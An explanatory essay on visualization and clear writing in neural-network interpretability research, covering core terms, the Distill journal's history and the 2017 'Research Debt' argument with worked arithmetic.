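# Explanatory writing and visualization in interpretability research

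## What interpretability researchers study and why they rely on pictures

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes internally. A neural network is a program made of many small units arranged in layers. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. The network learns these weights from data rather than having a programmer choose them, so engineers can print out every number in a network and still not know how it arrives at an answer. Researchers call the work mechanistic when it aims to identify what the parts of the network do and how they combine to produce an output.

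One tradition within this field treats clear writing, custom diagrams and interactive figures as part of the research. It runs from Distill, an online machine learning journal launched in 2017, to the Transformer Circuits thread, a website where the AI company Anthropic publishes its interpretability work. People in this tradition put far more effort into drawings than is usual in most of computer science. They do so partly because they study more material than anyone could read, and partly because of a belief, older than the tradition, about what an article should let its reader do.

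### The basic terms

A neuron is one unit of a network. It outputs a single number, called its activation, which changes with the input. In an image network, a neuron has one activation at each position in the picture. In a language model, it has one for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Data visualization empowers", which makes four tokens because the last word splits into "em" and "powers". Researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is high.

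A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve or the name of a city. Sometimes a single neuron tracks a single feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fire for curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to its own orientation. But a feature can also correspond to a weighted sum of several neurons' activations. For example, 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's might track curves better than either neuron does alone. Researchers call such a sum a direction, because its weights define a line through the space of possible activations.

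A circuit is a set of features, and the weights between them, that together carry out a computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining features from earlier layers. It responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues concluded that it was not detecting anything the three have in common. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. Such neurons make circuits hard to read, because if two connected neurons each respond to five things, the single weight between them represents 25 possible links.

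Superposition is the hypothesis that polysemantic neurons exist because a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. For example, suppose the activations of two neurons are the two axes of a sheet of paper. Only two directions on the sheet can be at right angles, but three features fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, the value measured along its own direction is 1 and the value along each of the other two is −0.5 (the cosine of 120 degrees), so a network that sets negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If two features are present at that strength, the value along each of their directions is only 0.5. This arrangement causes little error as long as the features rarely occur together. Olah and colleagues had this condition in mind when they found that InceptionV1 spreads its car feature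 over neurons that mostly detect dogs. The arrangement also guarantees polysemantic neurons, since each of the two neurons must respond to at least two of the three features.

A sparse autoencoder separates features that overlap in a layer's activations. Researchers train this second network to represent the activations with a few active features from a very large list, and to rebuild the original activations from those few. For the token "Denver", several thousand activations might be reduced to a dozen active features, including one for city names and one for the western United States. The features have no labels, so someone has to look at what activates each one and decide what to call it.

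Attention heads are components of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A head moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, and each head has its own way of determining which positions to connect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) cites heads that connect verbs with their objects, such as "baked" with "cake", and others that connect pronouns with the nouns they refer to, such as "her" with "lawyer".

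### Twelve million numbers

A layer of 4,000 neurons in a language model produces 4,000 activations for each token in a text. For a text of 3,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article, that is 12 million values. Reading one value every second without stopping would take about 139 days, and the model has other layers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a list of raw activations as "opaque to a human reader". Moreover, 3,000 tokens is a tiny sample by research standards. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) compared neurons' strongest responses against a collection of 10 billion tokens, for which a layer of 4,000 neurons would produce 40 trillion values.

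Summary statistics, the usual way to handle too many numbers, can hide what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on three tokens, each of them "Colorado", and 0 on the other 2,997. Its average is 0.01, the same as that of a second neuron that has an activation of 0.01 on every token and so carries no information about the text. A measure of spread would distinguish these two neurons, but it would not distinguish the first from a third that has an activation of 10 on "cat", "car" and "tornado" and 0 on every other token. The first and third neurons have the same values in a different order, so their averages, spreads, maximums and histograms are identical. Researchers have to see the activations next to the text to tell that the first neuron responds only to "Colorado" and the third is polysemantic.

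Real neurons resemble the spiky ones in this example. Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they were testing, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from activations above the 97th percentile of its values or below the 3rd. An average is a very poor summary of such a distribution, because the many weak values swamp the few that matter and strong negative activations cancel strong positive ones.

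Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic made the general argument for relying on pictures in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They start from Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted. Established sciences can rely on summary statistics because they know what those statistics measure, but interpretability researchers do not yet agree on what they should measure. Standard charts do not solve this problem, because a line plot requires someone to reduce each result to one number first. Researchers therefore make custom graphics, which Olah and Jermyn compare to the glassware that many early chemists had to make for themselves.

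This is a good argument against relying on averages, but a weaker one for any particular picture. A page that shows the ten tokens on which a neuron fires most strongly leaves out the other 2,990, and somebody chose which ten to show. Olah and Jermyn concede that with qualitative work it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself". Pictures are also not the only alternative to a statistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train language models to translate activations into written descriptions, which are easy to read but need checking for the same reason pictures do.

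### From explorable explanations to the Transformer Circuits thread

The interface designer Bret Victor stated the conviction about articles clearly in his essay *Explorable Explanations* (Victor, 2011). He complained that a book or website shows only the author's argument. Readers who wonder about an assumption can't test it, so they end up blindly trusting or distrusting it. Victor's remedy was to build the author's model into the text. One example is a Californian ballot proposal to add $18 to car owners' annual registration bills to pay for state parks. The reader can drag the $18 up or down, or change who pays, and the next paragraph changes to show the new budget, the new number of visitors and what happens to the parks.

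Another example is a textbook passage about a digital audio filter. By changing the settings, a reader discovers that the formula in the text is only an approximation and finds out where it fails. Victor wanted interaction for this kind of checking, and disliked widgets that leave users to work everything out alone. The author still has to guide the reader, and the passage still has to make sense to someone who doesn't interact with it.

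At first, the form spread more in newspapers than in journals. Zhao and Elmqvist (2022), in *The Stories We Tell About Data*, report that ten of the forty most popular *New York Times* articles of 2014 were interactive pieces from a single department. Cho and colleagues trace the form's history in machine learning through blog posts that Olah began publishing in 2014. Olah's *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) starts by observing that deep networks are generally hard to understand, while networks with only a few dimensions are much easier to explore. In a later post, whose opening Durusau reproduced in *Visualizing MNIST* (2014), Olah explained that people reason easily about two or three dimensions, but machine learning works in thousands. On this view, a good diagram translates those thousands of dimensions into the few that people can handle.

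*Distill* was a journal for the kind of explanatory writing that had appeared on blogs. Carter and Olah (2017) announced it in its own pages on March 20, 2017, arguing that notations, analogies and visualizations belong to "the heart of science". They already called the result of neglecting these "research debt". In a typical *Distill* article, on a statistical method called Gaussian processes, readers can move controls to change the figures. From March 2020 to April 2021 the journal also ran the Circuits thread, a series of short articles on the neurons of InceptionV1 that began with *Zoom In*.

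Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* continued this work in December 2021, shifting from image models to language models. According to its index, the newer research builds "heavily" on the Distill series. The thread's first entries included a mathematical framework for transformers and PySvelte, software for connecting research code to interactive web diagrams. It later published work using sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer in October 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, in May 2024. In March 2025, it added diagrams of the steps between a single prompt and the model's answer.

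The goals of these projects have since narrowed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) described the Google DeepMind interpretability team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly useful problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Part of that work is explaining to the public why a model misbehaved, so clear explanation is still needed. Tigges and colleagues dispute that superposition makes neurons unreadable.

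### Understanding, trust and use

In 2020 Olah and colleagues noted that interpretability had no shared way of judging results. Researchers from deep learning tended to want a benchmark, and those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, under which researchers make claims about a network that an experiment could refute. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. It is more useful to ask separately whether readers of an essay, journal or diagram understood the finding, whether they had good reason to trust it, and whether others built on it.

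Experiments on readers give direct evidence of whether they understand an explanation. Cho and colleagues ran one with 90 participants, comparing a blog and a video with an interactive tool that explains how transformers generate text. The tool gave non-experts a statistically significant advantage in understanding, which is decent evidence that interaction can help people learn. But the tool explains the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Experts already knew that design, so readers' answers could be checked against established facts. For a new finding, answers can only be checked against the researchers' own interpretation, and a reader can fully understand an explanation that is wrong. The tool's popularity is weaker evidence, because the figure of more than 490,000 users doesn't show how many of them understood the explanation.

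Trusting an explanation requires a different kind of evidence, as the history of attention heads shows. Maps of which words a head connects look so much like grammar that researchers took them as explanations of what the model was doing. Kadem and Zheng recount how two findings undermined this reading in 2019. One group of researchers found very different attention patterns that produced identical predictions, and another found that removing the most-attended words often changed little. Researchers learned to distinguish plausible explanations, which match human intuition, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when somebody alters the model. An explanation can have either property without the other. Since a well-drawn figure makes any explanation more plausible, its appeal should not count as evidence that the explanation is faithful. That evidence has to come from an intervention,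 such as switching off a head or editing a weight and getting the predicted result, or from a replication by people with no stake in the original. Goodfire attempted a replication in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which applies Anthropic's diagram-making method to a mechanism simple enough to know in advance. Figures that let readers query the data themselves, as Victor wanted, also help if the data could show the author to be wrong. In a 2024 postscript, Victor recommended Distill but wrote that almost all explorable articles teach, whereas the original idea was an argument that readers could rebut by changing its model.

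The terms, tools and methods that researchers adopt are evidence that they built on a finding, and the evidence is stronger when those researchers come from outside the team that produced it. Tigges and colleagues wanted to restore the neuron as a unit of analysis, and they still had to make their case using the terms polysemanticity, superposition and circuits. However, one of the five authors, Nick Cammarata, also co-wrote *Zoom In*. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. They released code and an interactive demo, and incorporated an improvement from a separate variant, the R-lens. This does build on earlier work, but Lindsey belongs to the team that introduced the lens.

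An explanation can also keep influencing readers when researchers get little use from it. Another writer based a 2025 essay, *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*, on Olah's 2014 post on topology. In the online discussion of that essay, Olah wrote that after a decade of trying to understand networks, the topological view had not helped much and other ideas had worked a lot better.

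## The 2017 essay on research debt

Two days after announcing *Distill*, Chris Olah and Shan Carter published a short essay there on the problem they wanted the journal to address. In *Research Debt* (2017), they compare entering a research field to climbing a mountain. Newcomers struggle up through everything earlier researchers left behind, then add a few stones at the top, which makes the climb a little longer for the next person. Researchers often take pride in this, because a high mountain shows how much a field has achieved. Olah and Carter think the climb could be far easier if more people built staircases by writing really good tutorials, reviews and textbooks, which hardly anyone does.

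The word "debt" comes from programming. Programmers who take shortcuts to finish software sooner find it harder to change later, and they call the extra work technical debt. A researcher who publishes a confusing paper makes a similar trade. Olah and Carter add that people have stopped noticing the debt. Readers are so used to mediocre explanations that they treat an excellent one as a one-off miracle rather than a standard others could meet.

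### The forms of debt

Olah and Carter list four forms of research debt. The simplest is poor exposition, where an important idea has no good explanation and every reader has to struggle with a bad one. An undigested idea is a harder problem, because nobody has yet published the analogies and language that would make it easy. Fields also get stuck with bad abstractions and notation, often the first ones anyone tried. The essay's examples are electric charge, where an object with extra electrons counts as negative, and the number pi, where a full turn is 2π radians, so a quarter turn is π/2 and students have to get used to a fraction that is off by a factor of two.

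The last form is noise. Researchers face a large number of papers and have no easy way to filter them. They often have to struggle through a whole paper just to get a one-sentence summary of it. Olah and Carter think noise is the main way experts experience research debt.

An editor can fix poor exposition, but an undigested idea needs more research, which Olah and Carter call distillation. They argue that this work often transforms the idea. For example, clearer writing about Roman numerals wouldn't make it much easier to multiply XXIII by XIV, but writing the numbers as 23 and 14 lets children use a procedure they can learn in school. By this reasoning, distillation can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so researchers can't hand it to non-experts or expect one textbook author to do it for a whole field. Olah and Carter also think that people who can't explain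 an idea well often don't fully understand it.

### What a poor explanation costs

Interpretive labor is the work of getting an idea across, which the author and the reader share. An author who does less of it leaves more for each reader, so when a paper has many readers, they all repeat work the author could have done once. Olah and Carter define research debt as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor".

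They put this into a formula in a footnote. Suppose N researchers each explain one idea, and everybody reads everybody else. If an explanation takes *a* hours to write and *b* hours to understand, each person spends

*a* + *b*(N − 1) hours.

Olah and Carter write this as O(*a* + *b*N). This notation ignores constants like *a* and *b*, but their argument depends on them. They give no values for either. As an illustration, a poor explanation might take 5 hours to write and 3 to understand, and a careful one 40 hours to write and 1 to understand.

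| Researchers (N) | Hours each, poor explanations | Hours each, careful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 49 |
| 19 | 59 | 58 |
| 50 | 152 | 89 |
| 200 | 602 | 239 |

Careful writing saves more time than it takes only once a group reaches 19 people. In a group of 200, it saves each person 363 hours.

The same arithmetic is behind the claim that fields fragment. If each researcher can spare 300 hours, a field with poor explanations can have 99 members who all follow one another's work, and a field with careful explanations can have 261. Beyond that size, people cope by specializing. Olah returned to this point in a 2021 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He noted that the total effort of explaining grows linearly with the size of the field, while that of understanding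 grows quadratically. For 200 people, that means 200 explanations and 39,800 readings.

But no one in a large field reads everyone else's work. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted about 4,500 papers in 2024. Reading them all would take about 13,500 hours at 3 hours each, or more than six years of full-time work. Even at 1 hour each, it would take over two years. Good writing could not keep a field this large from dividing into specialties, and some specialization is a sensible division of labor.

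The argument for careful writing still holds when it is based on the number of readers per paper instead of the size of the field. In the example, careful writing takes the author 35 extra hours and saves each reader 2, so it saves time overall for any paper with at least 18 readers. If only five specialists read the paper, it saves them 10 hours in total, which is less than the extra time the author spent.

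The formula also counts the time people spend reading but not the benefit they get from it. If a poor explanation attracts 100 readers and a careful one attracts 300, the total rises from 305 hours to 340, although three times as many people understand the idea. Olah made a related point when he told Wiblin that an explanation becomes much more valuable once it is better than every alternative, because it then draws most of the readers.

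A further assumption is that more work by the author makes reading easier, but Olah described experts who make a confusing explanation worse by revising it. They have already memorized the terms, so they keep adding detail without noticing that it overloads the reader's working memory. This increases both the author's effort (*a*) and the reader's effort (*b*).

Olah and Carter give the example that Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save humanity 30 hours. The arithmetic is fine, since 100,000 seconds is 27.8 hours. But the gain is modest, and an author who spent a week of work to save that second would lose time overall. The argument is much stronger for explanations that save each reader an hour.

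### Who pays and who gains

In the 200-person example, suppose one author switches to careful writing and nobody else does. The other 199 researchers save 2 hours each, 398 hours in total, while the careful author's total rises from 602 hours to 637. Everyone would be better off if everyone took care, but each author does better by leaving it to the others. Careless writing also takes time from future students, who have no say in how today's papers are written.

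Olah and Carter reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They acknowledge that some researchers want their work to look difficult, but they think the main reason for bad explanations is that most good researchers don't find explaining worth the time it takes away from new results. In their view, many people would like to distill research but lack a career path, places to learn and role models, because colleagues don't count distillation as a real contribution. With *Distill*, they tried to change that by giving such work the standing of a journal publication.

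By 2021 Olah had partly changed his mind. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he no longer believed that a lack of reward was the main obstacle. The work is hard, and the people who do it usually have a strong personal drive. If a tutorial counts as much as an ordinary paper but takes five times the effort, few people will write one to advance their careers, so recognition alone won't produce many distillers.

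Authors do benefit from clear writing, though. In *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), professional editors spent about 6 hours on each of 30 papers by economics PhD students. Thirty economists then judged a mix of original and edited papers. They weren't told about the editing, and none saw both versions of the same paper. They rated the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations higher and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. But the economists typically spent under five minutes on a paper, and the editors concentrated on titles, abstracts and introductions. The experiment therefore shows that authors gain from better exposition, but not whether they gain from the slower work of digesting an idea.

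Early replies to the essay were more optimistic about making progress. Lucy Keer, who had left physics after a thesis, agreed in *Research debt, double distilled* (2017) that distillers need different support from other researchers, since they repeatedly go over known material instead of racing towards new results. But Keer thought that explanations better than the current ones were "a very, very easy target to hit", and that anyone could help by polishing some half-decent notes and putting them online.

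People working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, later tried something close to this. In *Call For Distillers*, Wentworth (2022) described spending about two months writing up a piece of mathematics after roughly working it out, and still being unhappy with the explanation. Wentworth wanted specialists to take over some of this work, either independently or alongside a particular researcher. A student distillation contest followed within weeks, and then a six-week course, which its organizers introduced in *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*. A commenter looking back at Wentworth's post thought some of the results were great but many were "kinda meh", because most of the writers were beginners using distillation to learn. This is one person's impression, but it fits Olah and Carter's warning about outsourcing better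 than Keer's optimism. Some distillers in the field have had more expertise, such as Neel Nanda, who wrote a widely used glossary of interpretability terms.

### Whether anyone can measure the debt

Some symptoms of research debt can be measured. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, analyzed the titles and abstracts of 24,772 NeurIPS papers. From 1987 to 2024, the number of accepted papers grew about 50-fold, and acronyms in titles rose from 0.33 to 3.21 per 100 words. About 89 percent of the acronyms in NeurIPS abstracts appeared fewer than ten times, compared with 79 percent across science as a whole. These rare acronyms are a fairly clear example of research debt, because readers have to learn them but almost never use them again.

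Their evidence on readability is less convincing. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the average NeurIPS abstract fell from about 24 to 13. But the formula uses only sentence length and syllables per word, so it can't detect an undigested idea or a bad abstraction. For example, "The sheaf is flabby" scores about 97 out of 100 but means nothing to a reader who hasn't studied the relevant mathematics.

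Readability scores also have no stable relationship with the quality of research. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the most-cited tenth of NeurIPS papers scored only 2.1 points higher than the least-cited tenth. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found instead that, among papers written without AI assistance, those with harder prose were more likely to be published. They saw the same pattern in reviewers' scores at ICLR, another machine learning conference. Perhaps difficult results need difficult sentences, or perhaps such sentences impress reviewers. Either way, readability scores are not a good measure of research debt.

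A better test would give readers different explanations of the same idea, then record how long they took and what they could do afterwards. Cho and colleagues came closer with a 90-participant experiment, but it covered only one topic. Until someone runs such a test across many papers, research debt is a useful description of a problem, but a field can't track it as a quantity.

### Early ideas and wrong ideas

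Most new ideas don't last, so polishing them all would be wasteful. Suppose ten papers have the same writing and reading times as in the earlier example, and that nine have 5 readers each and one has 100. Careful explanations of all ten would take 350 extra hours and save readers only 290. Polishing only the successful paper would take 35 hours and could save up to 200, depending on how many people had already read it. Olah and Carter accept this up to a point. They compare young ideas to engineering prototypes and object only when researchers put an idea in a paper and then abandon it.

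Deciding when to stop and explain an idea is difficult. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), about research done with AI, gives a rule for a related problem. An unchecked idea is harmless until somebody uses it to support another claim or design an experiment, when it becomes a liability. By the same logic, authors should explain an idea properly before other work starts to depend on it. Waiting has a drawback, however, because writing an explanation is one of the ways authors find their own mistakes.

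In the interview, Olah recalled an article in which the mathematician William Thurston described how he had, in Olah's paraphrase, effectively killed a field by solving its accessible problems without explaining the results. Other people could not build on the work and got no credit for redoing it.

A more serious objection is that clear writing can help a wrong idea spread. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that people use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought about something enough. They need a signal like this because nobody has time to investigate everything fully. But people can have the feeling without understanding the idea, and then they stop asking questions before they find the flaw. An author who doesn't care about accuracy has an advantage, because they can make a false system as neat as they like.

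Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and bureaucratic metrics. Scientists can protect themselves by testing predictions, which voters and consumers often can't do, but only if they take the time. In the experiment by Feld and colleagues, economists rated the same research higher when it was better written, as Nguyen's argument would predict for hurried readers. Olah's 2014 post on topology may be a mild case from interpretability, since it kept attracting followers after Olah had found the approach of little use.

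This objection shows that the formula is incomplete, because *b* includes the time to understand a claim but not the time to check it. A good explanation should reduce both, for instance by stating what evidence would show the claim to be wrong. An explanation that reduces only the time to understand a claim makes it easier to believe but no easier to check. The objection still doesn't favor obscure writing, which makes mistakes harder to find.

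### Explanations on demand

When Olah and Carter wrote the essay, readers could not ask a language model to explain a paper. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) uses their definition of research debt and proposes "cognitive compilers", a broad effort to translate technical research into its most accessible forms. Language models are the obvious tool for this, and they could change both *a* and *b*.

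Language models have made papers easier to write. Kusumegi and colleagues looked for signs of AI assistance in the abstracts of about two million preprints. After authors began to show these signs, they posted 36 percent more papers on arXiv than similar authors who didn't, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN. These are correlations, and the data end in June 2024, before much more capable models arrived. More papers also mean more to read. If everyone in the 200-person field wrote 36 percent more, each person would have 271 papers by others to read instead of 199. To keep their total reading time the same, they would have to understand each paper in 2.2 hours instead of 3.

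The extra papers are also harder to sort. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose went with a lower chance of publication among AI-assisted manuscripts, but a higher chance among other papers. Polished writing used to be a rough sign of careful work, but it no longer is. In Olah and Carter's terms, this adds to the noise. AI search, however, seems to help people find things. After Microsoft added AI chat to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened a wider range of documents than those who came through Google, including more books and more papers with few citations.

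An author who saves time on the writing may also skip some of the thinking. Hogg (2026) argues this in *Agentic research is oxymoronic*, after eight months of almost daily work with AI agents in astronomy. Hogg objects to letting agents write all or most of a paper because interpreting the results is part of the research. The argument relies heavily on a definition of research that requires human input, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that definition. But Olah and Carter give a more practical reason for the same worry. If researchers come to understand an idea by explaining it, a group that delegates its explanations may publish clear papers about ideas that none of its members understands.

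Readers could save a lot of time. Suppose a model cuts the time to understand a poorly explained paper from 3 hours to 1, and the reader spends another half hour checking the model's explanation against the paper. In the 200-person field, each researcher's total falls from 602 hours to about 304. That is still more than the 239 hours with careful authors, but it requires no extra effort from any author. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, and the result depends on readers doing the check. *Managing Verification Debt* warns that people can mistake familiarity with an AI-assisted line of reasoning for understanding.

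Asking another model whether an explanation is clear may not give a reliable answer either. Rangarajan and Krishnan had six language models rate the readability of NeurIPS abstracts, and the ratings rose after 2022, while traditional formulas showed readability declining more steeply. The formulas are crude and the models were fairly small, so it's hard to know which to believe without asking human readers.

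Even a perfect private explanation leaves some research debt. If 200 people each ask a model about the same confusing paper, they get 200 separate explanations to check, and the paper stays just as confusing for the next reader. When an author publishes a better notation or analogy, every later reader benefits, and anyone who spots a mistake can have it corrected for everyone.

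## The journal Distill, 2017 to 2021

*Distill* gave interactive articles peer review, a permanent identifier and a listing in Google Scholar so that researchers could get academic credit for explanations, as they would for any other paper. The editors also wanted better explanations than most authors could produce alone, so they did a good deal of the work themselves. They stopped taking submissions in 2021 because the academic credit had mattered less than they hoped and the editing had exhausted them.

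### How the journal worked

Most scientific papers are PDFs laid out like printed pages. Michael Nielsen, an adviser to *Distill*, complained in a launch essay (2017) that most academic journals were "stuck in the early 1900s". He hoped readers would work directly with machine learning models inside an article. *Distill* articles were web pages, which authors wrote in HTML with the journal's open-source template. The template handled styling and the usual academic features, and authors could program any figure that a browser could show.

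*Distill*'s submission guidelines allowed new research, tutorials, reviews, essays, datasets and tools, at whatever length served the reader. The editors warned that a good article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. Besides articles on interpretability, the journal published an essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell on why AI safety needs social scientists, and technical explainers such as *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs*.

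Review took place on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. An editor spent one to four weeks deciding whether a submission was a plausible fit, and outside reviewers then took one to three months. The journal published the reviewers' comments and the full history of drafts with each article. Readers could still report problems after publication, and if an author ignored a serious one, the editors could display it in the article's margin.

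*Distill*'s reviewers used a worksheet to score each article from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. One was the significance of the contribution, which could be a better explanation of a known result. Five covered communication: the article's structure, its writing, the style of its diagrams, their impact, and its readability given the difficulty of the topic. The other five covered scientific integrity: how well the evidence supported the claims, how frankly the authors discussed limitations, how easily others could replicate or refute the results, how well the article cited related work, and how honest it was overall.

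This is a stricter standard than most journals apply to prose, and it separates how good an article looks from how good its evidence is. But reviewers scored clarity by their own impression, and nobody had to show that readers had learned anything.

Several articles linked their diagrams to notebooks, web pages containing code that readers can edit and run. *Distill*'s 2018 editorial update described a continuous path from reading, through interactive diagrams and notebooks, to new experiments. By then, more than 6,000 people had opened the notebooks, which was about 3 percent of those who viewed the articles containing them but probably more readers than open the code for most papers.

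*Distill* also published a community discussion of one highly debated paper. The editors later wrote that reviewers put in orders of magnitude more effort when they think a paper really matters and expect other researchers to treat their reviews as scientific contributions.

### Gabriel Goh's article on momentum

The editors singled out Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) as one of the best examples of what they wanted. It is about a standard method for training neural networks. A training program measures how wrong a network's outputs are and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The simplest method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The step size, α, sets how far they move each time.

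Gradient descent is slow when the error resembles a long, narrow valley, because the program bounces between the steep sides and hardly advances along the floor. Momentum is a small change that helps by carrying over a fraction β of the previous movement into the next step, much as a heavy ball keeps rolling.

Goh explains this with a simplified, bowl-shaped error. Its advantage is that the distance to the lowest point splits into separate parts, one for each direction, and none of them affects the others. If λ is the curvature in some direction (how sharply the error bends upwards there), each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance in that direction by

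1 − αλ.

One of Goh's figures shows three directions, with curvatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and has a slider for the step size. The formula gives these multipliers for three positions of the slider:

| Step size α | Curvature 0.01 | Curvature 0.1 | Curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.98 |
| 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.79 | −1.10 |

With a step size of 1, the distance in the steepest direction falls to zero in one step, while the distance in the shallowest shrinks by only 1 percent per step. The best step size is about 1.98, where the distances in these two directions shrink equally slowly. At this setting, each step in the steepest direction overshoots the lowest point and lands on the other side. At 2.1, the distance in the steepest direction grows by 10 percent each step, although the distances in the other two directions keep shrinking.

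A static plot of the total error at a step size of 2.1 would show the error rising sharply, but not that a single direction was responsible. Goh's figure separates the three contributions, so a reader who drags the slider past 2 can see which one diverges. A row of static plots at different step sizes could also show this, but the slider lets readers choose the settings themselves, including ones Goh might not have thought to print, and see the results immediately.

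Another figure treats the distance in one direction as a weight hanging on a spring. The reader chooses β and watches the weight return to rest. If β is too low the weight creeps back, and if it is too high it swings to and fro. The fastest return comes at

β = (1 − √(αλ))².

For example, if αλ is 0.01, the best β is 0.81. In the long run the distance then shrinks by about 10 percent a step, compared with 1 percent for gradient descent.

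Readers can also set α and β together for the same three directions. Goh's formulas give a best step size of about 3.31 and a best β of about 0.67. Plain gradient descent would fail at that step size. With momentum, the distance to the minimum eventually shrinks by the same factor in every direction, about 0.82 a step. Reducing it to 1 percent of its starting value in all three directions takes 45 steps, compared with 231 for gradient descent at its best step size.

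Momentum takes more than the 23 steps that a factor of 0.82 alone would suggest, because the distance in the steepest direction first grows to almost four times its starting value. Goh warns in the article that the best settings guarantee the fastest progress only in the long run. Readers can easily skip over that warning, but they are much more likely to notice the effect when they move the sliders and see the error rise and fall on its way to zero.

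According to the editors, Goh also found gaps in a private way of thinking while turning it into interactive figures, because momentum evened out the differences between directions in ways Goh had not expected. The equal factors of 0.82 are an example of this evening out. This is only one anecdote, but it supports Olah and Carter's claim that explaining an idea can be part of the research.

### Readers and critics in 2018

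By August 2018, *Distill* had published 12 papers and had more than a million unique readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations each. The editors calculated that this would put *Distill* in the top 2 percent of indexed journals, but admitted that the comparison was a little unfair, since a journal that publishes few papers can more easily publish only influential ones.

Distill announced an annual prize for outstanding explanations, with a $125,000 endowment, and received 59 submissions. Some were lecture series many hours long, which the editors had no good way of judging, and more than seven months after the planned date they had not chosen a winner. The editors were volunteers with full-time research jobs, and they were also spending between 20 and 80 hours helping with a single article, so some authors got slow and indecisive reviews.

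The sharpest outside criticism came from Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018). Anderson wrote that it was tempting to dismiss *Distill* as a "corporate vanity journal". Anderson counted 26 authors across the ten items it had published by June 2018, of whom 21 worked at Google and 12 were editors of the journal. The 12 were actually three people counted once per article, with Olah counted six times, Carter five times and Arvind Satyanarayan once. Satyanarayan became an editor only after publishing there. Google also owned the journal's web domain. Carter and Olah had called *Distill* an independent organization at its launch, but Anderson found no record of it as a separate legal entity and got no reply from the editors when asking about this.

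Anderson was right to complain about ownership. Readers should be able to find out who runs a journal, and the editors could have explained it in a paragraph. The authorship figures are less troubling, because under *Distill*'s rules editors could not handle their own papers and an acting editor from outside took over. Readers could also look up the reviews, which is impossible at most journals. Still, the editors conceded that these conflicts kept coming up in such a small community. They had asked steering committee members to step in so often that they wanted another arrangement.

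In response to these problems, the editors withdrew their general offer of mentoring, set out a formal procedure for conflicts of interest and began looking for more editors. They also decided that *Distill* could stay small. Its main purpose, they wrote, was to make unusual kinds of research respectable and to show what was possible, which depended more on the quality of its articles than on their number.

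### Why the editors stopped

Three years later they no longer believed in that purpose. On July 2, 2021, the editorial team announced a one-year break by publishing *Distill Hiatus*, a statement drafted by Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. The team said it might extend the break indefinitely, and it did.

The editors had founded *Distill* to link traditional and online publishing, expecting authors to produce more explanations if a journal gave them academic credit for the work. Experience had led them to believe that the journal made little difference to credit, because more liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and more conservative ones did not value it more for being in *Distill*. They had also decided that the main obstacle for authors was the effort these articles take and the unusual combination of scientific and design skill they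 need, rather than the lack of a venue.

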